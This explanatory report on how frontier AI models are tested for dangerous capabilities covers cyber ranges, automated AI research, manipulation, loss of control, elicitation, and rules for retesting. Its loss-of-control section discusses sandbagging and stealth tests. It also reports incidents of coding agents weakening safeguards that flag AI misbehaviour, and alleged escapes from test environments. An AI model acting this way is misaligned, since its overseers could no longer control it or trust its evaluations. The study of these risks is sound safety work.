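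For this reason AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into from start to finish. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint of the same model succeeded in six of ten. The newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

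AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models beat the hardest range in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number of runs, and Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
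|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed; an unrelated fault stopped a twelfth | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators. The model started with a connection to the network but no password for it. Its task was to gain administrative control of the research section.

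Unlike earlier cyber ranges such as The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no attack path planted by its designers. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a test of whether a model can discover an attack path for itself and then exploit it. AISI gave the models only an objective. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

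The test was easier than a real attack in several respects. The network's computers had automated protection, but no human or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Nobody planted a weakness, but a mistake in the router's settings at the edge of the network let the models reach protected internal services directly. AISI had meant them to break into the outer machines first.

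AISI also ran the models without a person steering them, and it thinks a human operator, a bigger budget or a better scaffold could improve the results. It did not use the range to measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

The result is also hard to apply to a particular organisation. Zorz notes that Zero Energy is small, runs entirely on the company's own premises, and has no real users or ageing systems. Most organisations rely on cloud services. A real network might be harder to attack because it has a security team, or easier because it includes a forgotten old server.

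AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result measures their capability rather than what an ordinary customer could do with them. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The comparison between models is more reliable than any estimate of the danger to real companies. The success rate on this range rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% of completed runs with GPT-6 Astra. AISI expects to test other developers' models but has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's, so these results don't show how Anthropic's or Google's models would perform.

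### Automated AI research

The fear in this domain is that AI systems will do so much of the work of building their successors that progress happens faster than people can check it. Developers test for this partly with suites of well-defined research tasks that are scored automatically, such as making a training program run faster. They then compare the model's results with an engineer's. These tests are easy to repeat, but they leave out much of what makes research hard, including choosing what to work on.

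The other kind of evidence comes from a company's own researchers handing their work to AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a job over many steps. OpenAI published evidence of this kind on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, without human intervention, its agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

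Success rates varied widely by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models.

These percentages are estimates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post with the same main title dated 6 September, describes the method then used. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI grouped tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need and left out cases where the outcome was unclear. It updated the method for the November comparison, so the two sets of figures cannot reliably be combined into one trend.

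Success rates also depend heavily on whether they count tasks in which a person intervened. In the September post, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. Counting those tasks would make the success rate much higher but a weaker measure of automation.

The figures also do not isolate a change in the models because, as OpenAI cautions, researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. For example, if a team gives its agents equal amounts of monitoring and of code for running models, the success rates above produce an overall rate of 52%. If the team moves to 80% monitoring, the overall rate rises to 68% with no improvement in the agents. Changes in assignments can also lower the success rate, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder problems.

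OpenAI also reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. Agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers have also been posting fewer questions in one of the company's main technical support channels, apparently because they ask the agents first. These are all measures of activity, which can grow without producing better research.

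OpenAI found in September that high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what agents wrote. In interviews for the November post, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas sampled from GPT-6 Astra's development. They also said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the pre-training of GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests the division of labour is already shifting.

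Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take a human and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% cannot be used to rank Anthropic against OpenAI, because OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that people chose to delegate, not a share of all work.

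Neither measure directly shows whether progress is faster. METR tried to find out at Anthropic in an 11-week assessment between August and October 2026. METR staff studied internal performance data for released and unreleased models, along with computing and staffing records, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

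*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that growth in training computation does not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. There was no control group, because METR could not observe Anthropic working without AI over the same period.

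Outsiders also have to take much of the evidence on trust. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on a doubling in the pace of progress, and METR's interval includes a doubling. METR measured only tasks with clear answers, and the threshold has other conditions, so this result does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but it makes a crossing difficult to rule out with confidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed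 the company's early warning threshold.

### Manipulation

A model could do harm by changing what large numbers of people believe, or by talking someone in an important position into a bad decision. Developers and academics study this with persuasion experiments. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, some talk to a model that tries to change their minds, and then everyone rates the statement again. If agreement moves by eight points on a 100-point scale among those who talked to the model, and by one point in a control group, the model's effect is seven points.

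Such experiments can show that a conversation changes stated opinions, but they are much weaker evidence about the harm. Participants may return to their old view within weeks, and may never act on the new one. They also give the model their attention, which a stranger on the internet might struggle to get. Google's threshold refers to changes in both beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and experimenters cannot ethically try to cause severe changes in either.

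There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's preference for monitoring manipulation after release, because the danger depends on how many people a campaign reaches and for how long. Those depend on how the model is used, not on its weights. Manipulation is also easier to recognise when hundreds of accounts push the same message than in a single persuasive conversation, which may look like ordinary political argument.

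Monitoring, however, begins only once people are using the model, and the developer cannot observe copies that run on someone else's computers. It also gives no early warning about the next model. A developer could use persuasion experiments to compare successive models, even if it cannot convert the scores into an amount of harm.

### Loss of control

The concern in this domain is that a model might act against its developer's wishes and avoid being caught, so developers test whether it has the abilities to do so. Tests of situational awareness measure what the model can work out about its own circumstances, including whether it is being tested. Tests of stealth check whether it can do something forbidden without a monitor noticing. A model that fails both kinds of test is unlikely to evade oversight for long, so developers use them mostly to rule out this risk.

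Sandbagging is a particular problem for tests of situational awareness, because a model would need situational awareness to sandbag. A low score therefore becomes less reassuring as models' situational awareness improves.

Developers therefore also test behaviour. In a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its permissions. This is evidence of propensity, or what the model tends to do, and it would not show whether Astra could evade control if it tried.

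Incidents provide another kind of evidence. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. In November, California sued the company, alleging at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped from their test environments. Such cases show what models have done in real conditions, but they are a poor basis for measurement because nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed, and a company that watches its agents more closely will find more of them.

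The evidence from these domains justifies concern and closer monitoring. But there is no accepted scale for measuring either a model's capabilities or the level at which they become dangerous, so evaluators cannot yet say that a model is, for example, "15 points below the threshold".

### When scores reach the ceiling

A test stops being useful for comparison once every strong model passes it, which testers call saturation. ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws, is a recent example. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a commentary on the model's release, reports that Astra scored 100% on it but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test.

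Astra's perfect score showed that the test was too easy to measure the model's limits, not that Astra could exploit every flaw. Recent flaws are also less likely to appear in a model's training data, so part of the gap may exist because the training data described the older ones.

Saturation damages rule-out tests most. In the earlier invented example, 95% of models above the threshold passed, and so did 60% of those below it. Suppose models improve until 95% of those below the threshold also pass. A pass then leaves the developer's estimate unchanged at 20%. The developer must find a harder test or another kind of evidence, or act as though the model has crossed the threshold.

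Rebuilding a test lets it distinguish between models again, but the new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. A score of 39% on the new ExploitBench does not mean that Astra is weaker than an older model that scored 60% on the original. To keep a continuous record, testers need to run some older models on the new version too.

Evaluators can also compare time and cost when pass rates are the same. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but twelve successes in twelve runs is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 74% to 100%. The newer model took little more than a third of the time and cost about 40% as much. A lower cost changes what attackers can afford, even when the list of things the model can do stays the same.

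The opposite problem occurs at the bottom of the scale. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy did not show how close it was to succeeding, and the next model in the table succeeded in every run it completed. For early warning, a developer needs tests on which current models get some tasks right and others wrong. FrontierCyber's graded challenges work better for this. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them, and Astra solved 86 and left 140 unsolved.

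## Estimating what a model can do with better tools and more effort

Astra left 140 of FrontierCyber's challenges unsolved, but it may still be able to solve some of them. A failed attempt shows only that the model did not succeed with the tools, instructions and time the testers gave it. For this reason, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework treats the result of a one-time elicitation effort as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use and misuse.

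A test score is too high to serve as a lower bound if the training data contained the answers or the model cheated. The Frontier Model Forum lists checks for leaked test data among its good practices. The bound also applies only to the tasks in the test, so it does not set a minimum on the harm the model could cause.

### Better prompts, tools and test copies

Prompts are the easiest thing to change. Testers can show the model a few solved examples or ask it to reason step by step. They can also ask the same question in several ways to see whether a low score came from the wording.

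A scaffold can make a much larger difference, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* illustrates. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by ARC Prize, is a set of unfamiliar computer games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize tested Astra with two scaffolds. With the standard one, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. The other used features OpenAI had designed for its own models to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories. With it, the best score rose to 99.9%. This setup also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

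The standard software is useful for comparing models on equal terms, which is why ARC Prize will continue to report both results. A developer looking for dangerous capabilities needs the higher result, since an attacker has no reason to use the weaker set-up. But the games don't test dangerous capabilities, and a scaffold that adds 37 points to a game score might add much less to a cyber test score.

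Refusals also lower scores. Suppose a model refuses 40% of the tasks in a test and solves half of the others. It scores 30%, although it might have scored 50% if it had attempted everything. Testing low-refusal copies of the model removes most of this error. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may also fine-tune these copies on the capability of concern, as a determined attacker might.

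Such training can add a great deal in a narrow field. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, describe an early case in which researchers fine-tuned Google's PaLM models on carefully cleaned scientific papers. On two difficult sets of maths and science problems, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, or weights, then beat the ordinary version with 540 billion. Evaluators who leave out this step are assuming that attackers will not or cannot do the same. That may be reasonable for a model that customers can reach only through the developer's filters, but it isn't reasonable if the weights are public or somebody steals them. (A fine-tune that people actually use is a changed product and needs its own tests.)

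Testers can't keep looking for ways to improve a model's performance indefinitely. The Forum suggests that when a model is a small step up from an earlier one, they may be able to estimate the gains from elicitation using their previous assessments, while a bigger jump calls for new experiments. Testers also need to find out why a model failed. If a skilled attacker could sometimes get around the difficulty, the failure offers only limited reassurance. The best evidence of safety is a limitation that remains after testers have fixed the tools and tried the techniques a realistic attacker would use.

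### Measuring improvements in training computation

Davidson and colleagues proposed the compute-equivalent gain as a common measure for improvements that are hard to compare, such as a prompt that adds ten points to a maths test and a web browser that adds five to a quiz. It is the factor by which training computation would have to grow to give the same improvement. If a model trained with computation C reaches a higher score with a new tool, and would have needed computation C′ to reach that score without it, the gain is C′/C.

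Suppose that a test score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in training computation, and that a tool adds 7 points. The tool then has the same effect as increasing training computation by a factor of 10^(7/10), or about 5. Davidson and colleagues made the same calculation for a program that rates a model's solutions to maths problems. Training the program on reasoning in which humans had marked each step, instead of only the final answer, added about 8 points. A 200-fold increase in training computation had added 20 points, so the improvement was equivalent to multiplying the computation by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

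"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" compared techniques for improving trained models, using results that other researchers had published by 2023. Most of the techniques it could measure improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Any fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The individual figures are now out of date, but they were early evidence that people who could not afford to train a frontier model could still improve one.

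The measure becomes misleading when extra training barely raises a test score. If a tenfold increase in computation had added only 2 points in the first example, the same 7-point tool would have counted as a gain of more than 3,000, without being any more useful. One of the 2023 estimates, for fine-tuning combined with a vote among many answers, was 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these figures implausible. A developer also cannot safely multiply the gains from different techniques, because two that each give a fivefold gain probably overlap. The measure may be meaningless for agents, since a model without tools cannot search a network however long it was trained.

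### More computation for each task

Evaluators usually limit how long a model may work on a task. They often set the limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The limit mattered little for older models, because they soon lost track of the task.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that this had changed. AISI and Irregular each reran some of their private cyber tasks with much larger budgets, which for AISI meant 50 million tokens per attempt. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and the models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

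AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, an increase of about 5.4 percentage points for each doubling of the token budget. A developer with a threshold of 20% would clear the model if it tested with 2 million tokens but restrict it if it tested with 50 million. The larger budget was affordable, at an average of about $10 per run and never more than $60, although a full assessment needs many tasks and several runs of each.

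A low token limit also cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. AISI estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task the best models complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14, measured in human working time. Newer models gained more than older ones, and over the previous year the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A developer that keeps its old limit for consistency may therefore underestimate how fast its models are improving.

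AISI researchers then ran six models on five other benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold, to check whether the pattern held outside cybersecurity (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). The gains below are averages across the models.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
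| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the limits were already generous, and on TerminalBench all six models were still improving when the test stopped. But on HealthBench, using 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an exploit.

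The benefit of extra computation varies even within cybersecurity. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that larger compute budgets brought more successes on an offensive benchmark but no meaningful improvement on a defensive one. An evaluator therefore can't measure the benefit in one domain and add it to the scores in another.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of the model's submissions was correct, and in half of the runs they told the model whether each submission was right. This is realistic for an exploit, which either works or doesn't, but less so for a question whose answer nobody knows. Solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks when they counted only the first or last submission. But they used only one scaffold and no elaborate search methods, so a more determined evaluator might have got higher scores.

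Irregular proposes choosing a token budget by calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high at small budgets because the model rarely finishes. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that would fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible limit for a tester with little money, and probably for a criminal too. It doesn't show what a government could achieve, since a well-funded attacker may accept a high price for one success. To estimate that, evaluators have to raise the budget until the success rate levels off, or report that it was still rising when they stopped.

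### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also start again after a failed attempt. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 - p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 - (1 - p)^k.

| Chance of success per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |

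A success rate of 1% looks negligible in a report, but someone who can afford 100 attempts would have nearly a two-in-three chance.

Real attempts are often not independent, because a model that lacks some necessary knowledge will lack it every time. Suppose a test has 100 tasks. For 50 of them, the model succeeds in one attempt out of five, and it can never solve the other 50. Its average success rate is 10%, so the formula predicts that it will solve 65 tasks with ten attempts at each. It will actually solve about 45, and more attempts cannot raise the total above 50.

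Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the formula gives an upper limit whenever attempts share hidden differences of this kind. In the data they examined, the differences lay mainly between problems, and repeated attempts at a single problem were close to independent. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same pattern in maths problems and in attempts to get around refusals. The formula worked for each task, but the average success rate across tasks rose more slowly because a few tasks had tiny chances of success. According to *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), putting an average success rate into the formula also overestimates how many tasks repeated attempts will solve in security assessments.

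*CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of software agents that operate a computer through its screen, provides a small example. On 29 game tasks, one agent solved 11 on the first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three. The formula predicts 22 within three. The agent solved ten of the 18 on every attempt. Evaluators can avoid the error by repeating each task several times and applying the formula to each task separately.

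In a real attack, the attempts may also depend on each other because a failed break-in can alert the defenders, who then close the weakness or lock the account. The formula is therefore better suited to an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the target than to one who has to work on the target itself.

Somebody also has to recognise the successful attempt. Bay and Yearick distinguish producing a right answer from picking it out, and show that choosing the most common answer stops improving results after a few dozen attempts. A hacker can see which exploit works, but a novice with 100 different laboratory procedures, one of them correct, would have to try them at the bench. The chance of at least one success is therefore a better guide to danger in cybersecurity than in biology.

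Evaluators with a fixed budget must also decide whether to spend it on one long attempt or several short ones. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the budget among ten attempts, the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose by only 3 points, and the three newest models did worse than with a single long attempt. That result comes from only 12 problems, but it is a reason to try both methods before recording a low score.

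### When progress comes from outside the model

Most of these methods don't change the released model's weights. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that gains from such methods now account for a growing share of progress, which is making rules built around individual models less effective. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which keeps an inventory of this kind.

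An inference gain is the benefit of more computation during use, and a systems gain is the benefit of scaffolds, tools or narrow fine-tuning. For example, Big Sleep, a Google system that gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its type to discover a previously unknown software flaw. An asset gain comes from something the developer does not have, such as a government's secret list of such flaws. Outside help can also make up for a model's small size. With a new method of combining its answers, an open model with only 4 billion parameters performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

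If they are right, a single score for each model is no longer enough, and each entry has to specify the whole system that the evaluators tested. An entry can also go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. Once someone publishes a scaffold that makes models much better at finding flaws, anyone can use it with any suitable model, so many companies may have to revise many entries at once, including those for old models.

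Some dangerous systems may not appear in any inventory. A company that builds an agent on another developer's model might make that model far more capable than the developer's tests suggested. The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators usually test models one at a time, but an attacker could use one model for ideas and another to carry them out.

One reply is that evaluators can update their elicitation standard. Goemans and colleagues mostly accept this. They think developers should worry less about the limit of a model's ability and ask "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" An entry might then record what a criminal group could do with $10,000 and three months. Developers could watch public leaderboards and code-sharing sites for new techniques and retest their existing models when one appears. They could also work with national security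 agencies on tests that use restricted material. But Goemans and colleagues doubt that any developer could anticipate everything its users will build. Results from tests with one agency's secret data also may not apply to another's.

A more basic objection is that the underlying model still limits what a scaffold can achieve. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the best-known systems relied on models at or near the frontier. They answer that gains from outside let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the highest level does not rise.

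The experiments on computing budgets lend the objection some support. Newer models generally reached higher scores with large budgets, so the benefit of extra computation depends partly on the model. An inventory by model still makes sense if each entry gives the scaffold and budget, and if staff repeat the tests when better techniques appear. Without repeat tests, the inventory will tend to understate the newest models' capabilities most.

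### How developers allow for what they missed

Even careful evaluators cannot test a model with techniques that have not been invented yet. A model may also recognise a test or perform below its ability, so elicitation can fail without evaluators noticing. Developers allow for this by acting before the measured score reaches the level that worries them. In its template for safety frameworks, METR (2025) asks for both state-of-the-art elicitation and "appropriate safety margins".

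Developers can build a margin into the scoring. In Anthropic's 2023 policy, as Davidson and colleagues describe it, a model passed a task if it succeeded in as few as 10% of attempts. A model with that success rate would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

They can also set an alert threshold below the capability threshold. The gap was 20 points in the sample entry, and staff might base it on experience. Suppose scaffolds published in the six months after earlier releases added 12 points to the scores, and a tenfold increase in the budget added another 8. A 20-point gap would cover both. If the evaluators already used the larger budget in their test, they should not count those 8 points again, so the entry has to state what the score already includes.

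Experience with earlier models may be a poor guide if techniques start to improve faster. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, which has since been replaced, let the company change the alert threshold or test more often if the rate of progress suggested that its safety buffer was no longer adequate. The company also tried to equip models with scaffolds during testing, so that the results would reflect the systems people were likely to build with them. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers can give a result an expiry date, because users often find better techniques soon after a release.

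OpenAI has also treated a threshold as crossed when it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. This protects against weak elicitation only if the staff have doubts. If a poor scaffold produces a score far below the threshold, they may confidently but wrongly rule out the danger. The size of the margin also depends on how often the developer tests.

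## When a new or changed model must be tested again

A developer can't repeat all its tests after every change to a model, so it needs a rule for which changes are large enough to require new tests. Under the earliest rules, a developer would test again once effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) had grown by a fixed factor, or once a fixed number of months had passed. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all since dropped these numerical thresholds. Their current rules depend on words such as "material" and "significantly", and much of the law uses similar terms.

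### The early numerical rules

| Developer and date | Rise in effective compute | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4-fold | Every 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2-fold, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | "As often as needed" |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6-fold | Every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |

OpenAI had the strictest written rule. Its beta framework called for enough testing to catch "any non-trivial capability change", and a doubling of effective compute was only one example of when to test. The preparedness team would also report to the company's leadership and board every month.

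Google chose the loosest figure, 6-fold, and described it as an aim. It planned to have its framework running by early 2025, but the second version, dated 4 February 2025, replaced the figures with a promise to test "regularly". The 6-fold aim therefore probably had little practical effect.

Anthropic gave the fullest account of how its testing interval related to its buffer. It designed its tests to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of 6 below the level of concern. Staff would repeat the tests at every 4-fold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. If a model fell just short of the warning level at one test, it would still be a factor of 1.5 (6/4) below the level of concern at the next. Anthropic wanted this margin so that training could continue during the tests. Google's interval and minimum buffer were both 6-fold, so in the worst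 case a model could have reached the capability threshold just as the next round of tests began.

### How to estimate effective compute

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model has K times the effective compute of a baseline model if it performs as well as the baseline would with K times as much training computation. This is the same idea as the compute-equivalent gain, but applied to a whole pre-trained model instead of a single technique.

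To make the estimate, researchers first train several models by the same method with different amounts of computation. They measure each model's loss, which is a score for how badly it predicts text that it did not see in training. The loss usually falls along a smooth curve:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the training computation, E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and A and α are constants that the researchers fit to their results. They then measure the new model's loss and use the curve to find how much computation the old method would have needed to match it. If R₁ is the removable part of the loss (L − E) for the last model they tested, and R₂ is the same quantity for the new one, the increase is:

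K = (R₁/R₂)^(1/α)

If α is 0.1, a new model counts as a 4-fold increase when its removable loss is 13% lower than its predecessor's. For a 2-fold increase, the loss must be about 7% lower, and for a 6-fold increase, about 16% lower.

These differences are small, and the answer depends heavily on the slope of the curve. If α is 0.08, the same 13% fall means a 5.7-fold increase, and if α is 0.12, it means a 3.2-fold increase. Two careful teams could therefore disagree about whether a model had passed the 4-fold mark. Anthropic planned to measure performance on a weighted mix of data relevant to its thresholds, such as code and science, which adds another choice. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace the measure.

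The rules would have required tests at different intervals. Anthropic's current policy includes the example of a developer that triples both its training computation and its algorithmic efficiency in the same year, which multiplies effective compute by 9. At that pace, a 2-fold rise takes about four months, a 4-fold rise between seven and eight, and a 6-fold rise nearly ten. Anthropic's rule to test every three months would have applied well before its 4-fold rule.

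### Why effective compute became a poor trigger

Effective compute is most useful when models improve mainly by getting better at predicting text. But reinforcement learning can make them much better at tasks while barely changing their loss on ordinary text. Suppose a developer spends 10% of a model's original training computation on reinforcement learning, and the model's success rate on a set of intrusion tasks more than doubles, from 20% to 45%. Raw computation has grown 1.1-fold and the loss-based estimate of effective compute has hardly moved, so neither would trigger a new test, even under OpenAI's 2-fold rule.

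The developer could estimate effective compute from the task scores if it knew how those scores rise with training computation under the old method. But if all the older models scored close to zero, the developer can't work out that relationship from their scores.

Extra computation during use is even harder to include. A larger token budget can raise a model's success rate several-fold, but the model's effective compute stays the same because its training has not changed.

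Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation improvements. The company said it counted in months because it had no better measure of the improvements' effect. But six months might bring only a minor improvement in prompting, or a new training method that greatly changes what models can do.

By then Anthropic had already relaxed its rules once, in October 2024. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because it had found that the shorter interval pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. It also dropped the fixed 6-fold buffer because it considered the science too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. It kept the 4-fold threshold as a first filter, based on automated tests in risky domains. A model below that threshold needed no further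 testing unless six months of improvements had accumulated or the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it.

The current policy has neither the 4-fold rule nor the six-month one, and OpenAI left its 2-fold rule out of its 2025 framework.

### Google's current rule

Google carries out a full critical capability assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance body would accept the remaining risk even from a model that had reached a critical capability level.

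1. After a post-training run, staff carry out a "material capability change assessment" on various checkpoints. They compare the new version with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment, looking at general benchmark scores and at basic facts such as the model's size, origin and types of input.
2. To judge whether a change matters, they may run lightweight versions of the early warning tests, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the model is still below Google's capability levels.
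3. They decide whether two conditions hold. The model must have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google must believe that this increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.
4. If both conditions hold, the new version needs another full assessment before its external release.

The result of the first step depends heavily on which earlier version staff compare the update with. Suppose a developer releases ten updates in a year and each adds 2 points to a test score. Staff who compare each update with the one before might never see a material change, even though the tenth update scores 20 points higher than the last version that had a full assessment.

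The second condition saves work when a model is far from dangerous. If Google accepted a model because it was far below the cyber level, the next version could improve considerably and still be acceptable for the same reason. However, skipping a new assessment is safe only if the earlier estimate was right. A weak scaffold in the last full assessment would make the model look further from the threshold than it was, so a new assessment would seem unnecessary.

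General benchmarks can also miss a narrow improvement. A model given extra training on software flaws may score about the same as before on mathematics, general knowledge and ordinary programming. The lightweight tests should catch such an improvement, but Google says only that it "may" run them.

If a full assessment shows that a model has reached an alert threshold, staff work out how close it is to the Critical Capability Level and prepare a response. If the model is still far from that level and its risks are acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test has turned out to be too easy, but Google could also get into the habit of raising the threshold each time a model reaches it. Outsiders would have difficulty telling the difference because Google doesn't publish the figures in its framework.

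For automated AI research, Google may also use evidence of how much its models have sped up its own work, because it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. This evidence can accumulate between checkpoints. In other domains, Google has to allow for attackers who put more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do.

### OpenAI's current rule

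OpenAI's rule depends on deployments as well as models. The Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address. If a model is already at High in cybersecurity and has matching safeguards, a slightly more capable version may need no new determination in that domain, as long as it could not plausibly reach Critical and the safeguards still fit.

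OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally;
- any agent that substantially advances the frontier, including important agents that only OpenAI's staff use;
- a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply;
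- an incremental update or a distilled model with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

The third example is a case that retesting rules based on training would miss. Releasing a model's weights doesn't change the model, but a test designed for access only through OpenAI's own service would no longer show what an attacker could do.

Developers distil a model by training another, usually smaller and cheaper, to imitate it, and quantise a model by storing its weights less precisely to save memory. OpenAI says that a distilled, fine-tuned or quantised version of a model below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think its capabilities have increased significantly. This default is sensible for distillation, since the copy is usually weaker than the original, but less obviously right for fine-tuning, which can make a model much better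 in one field.

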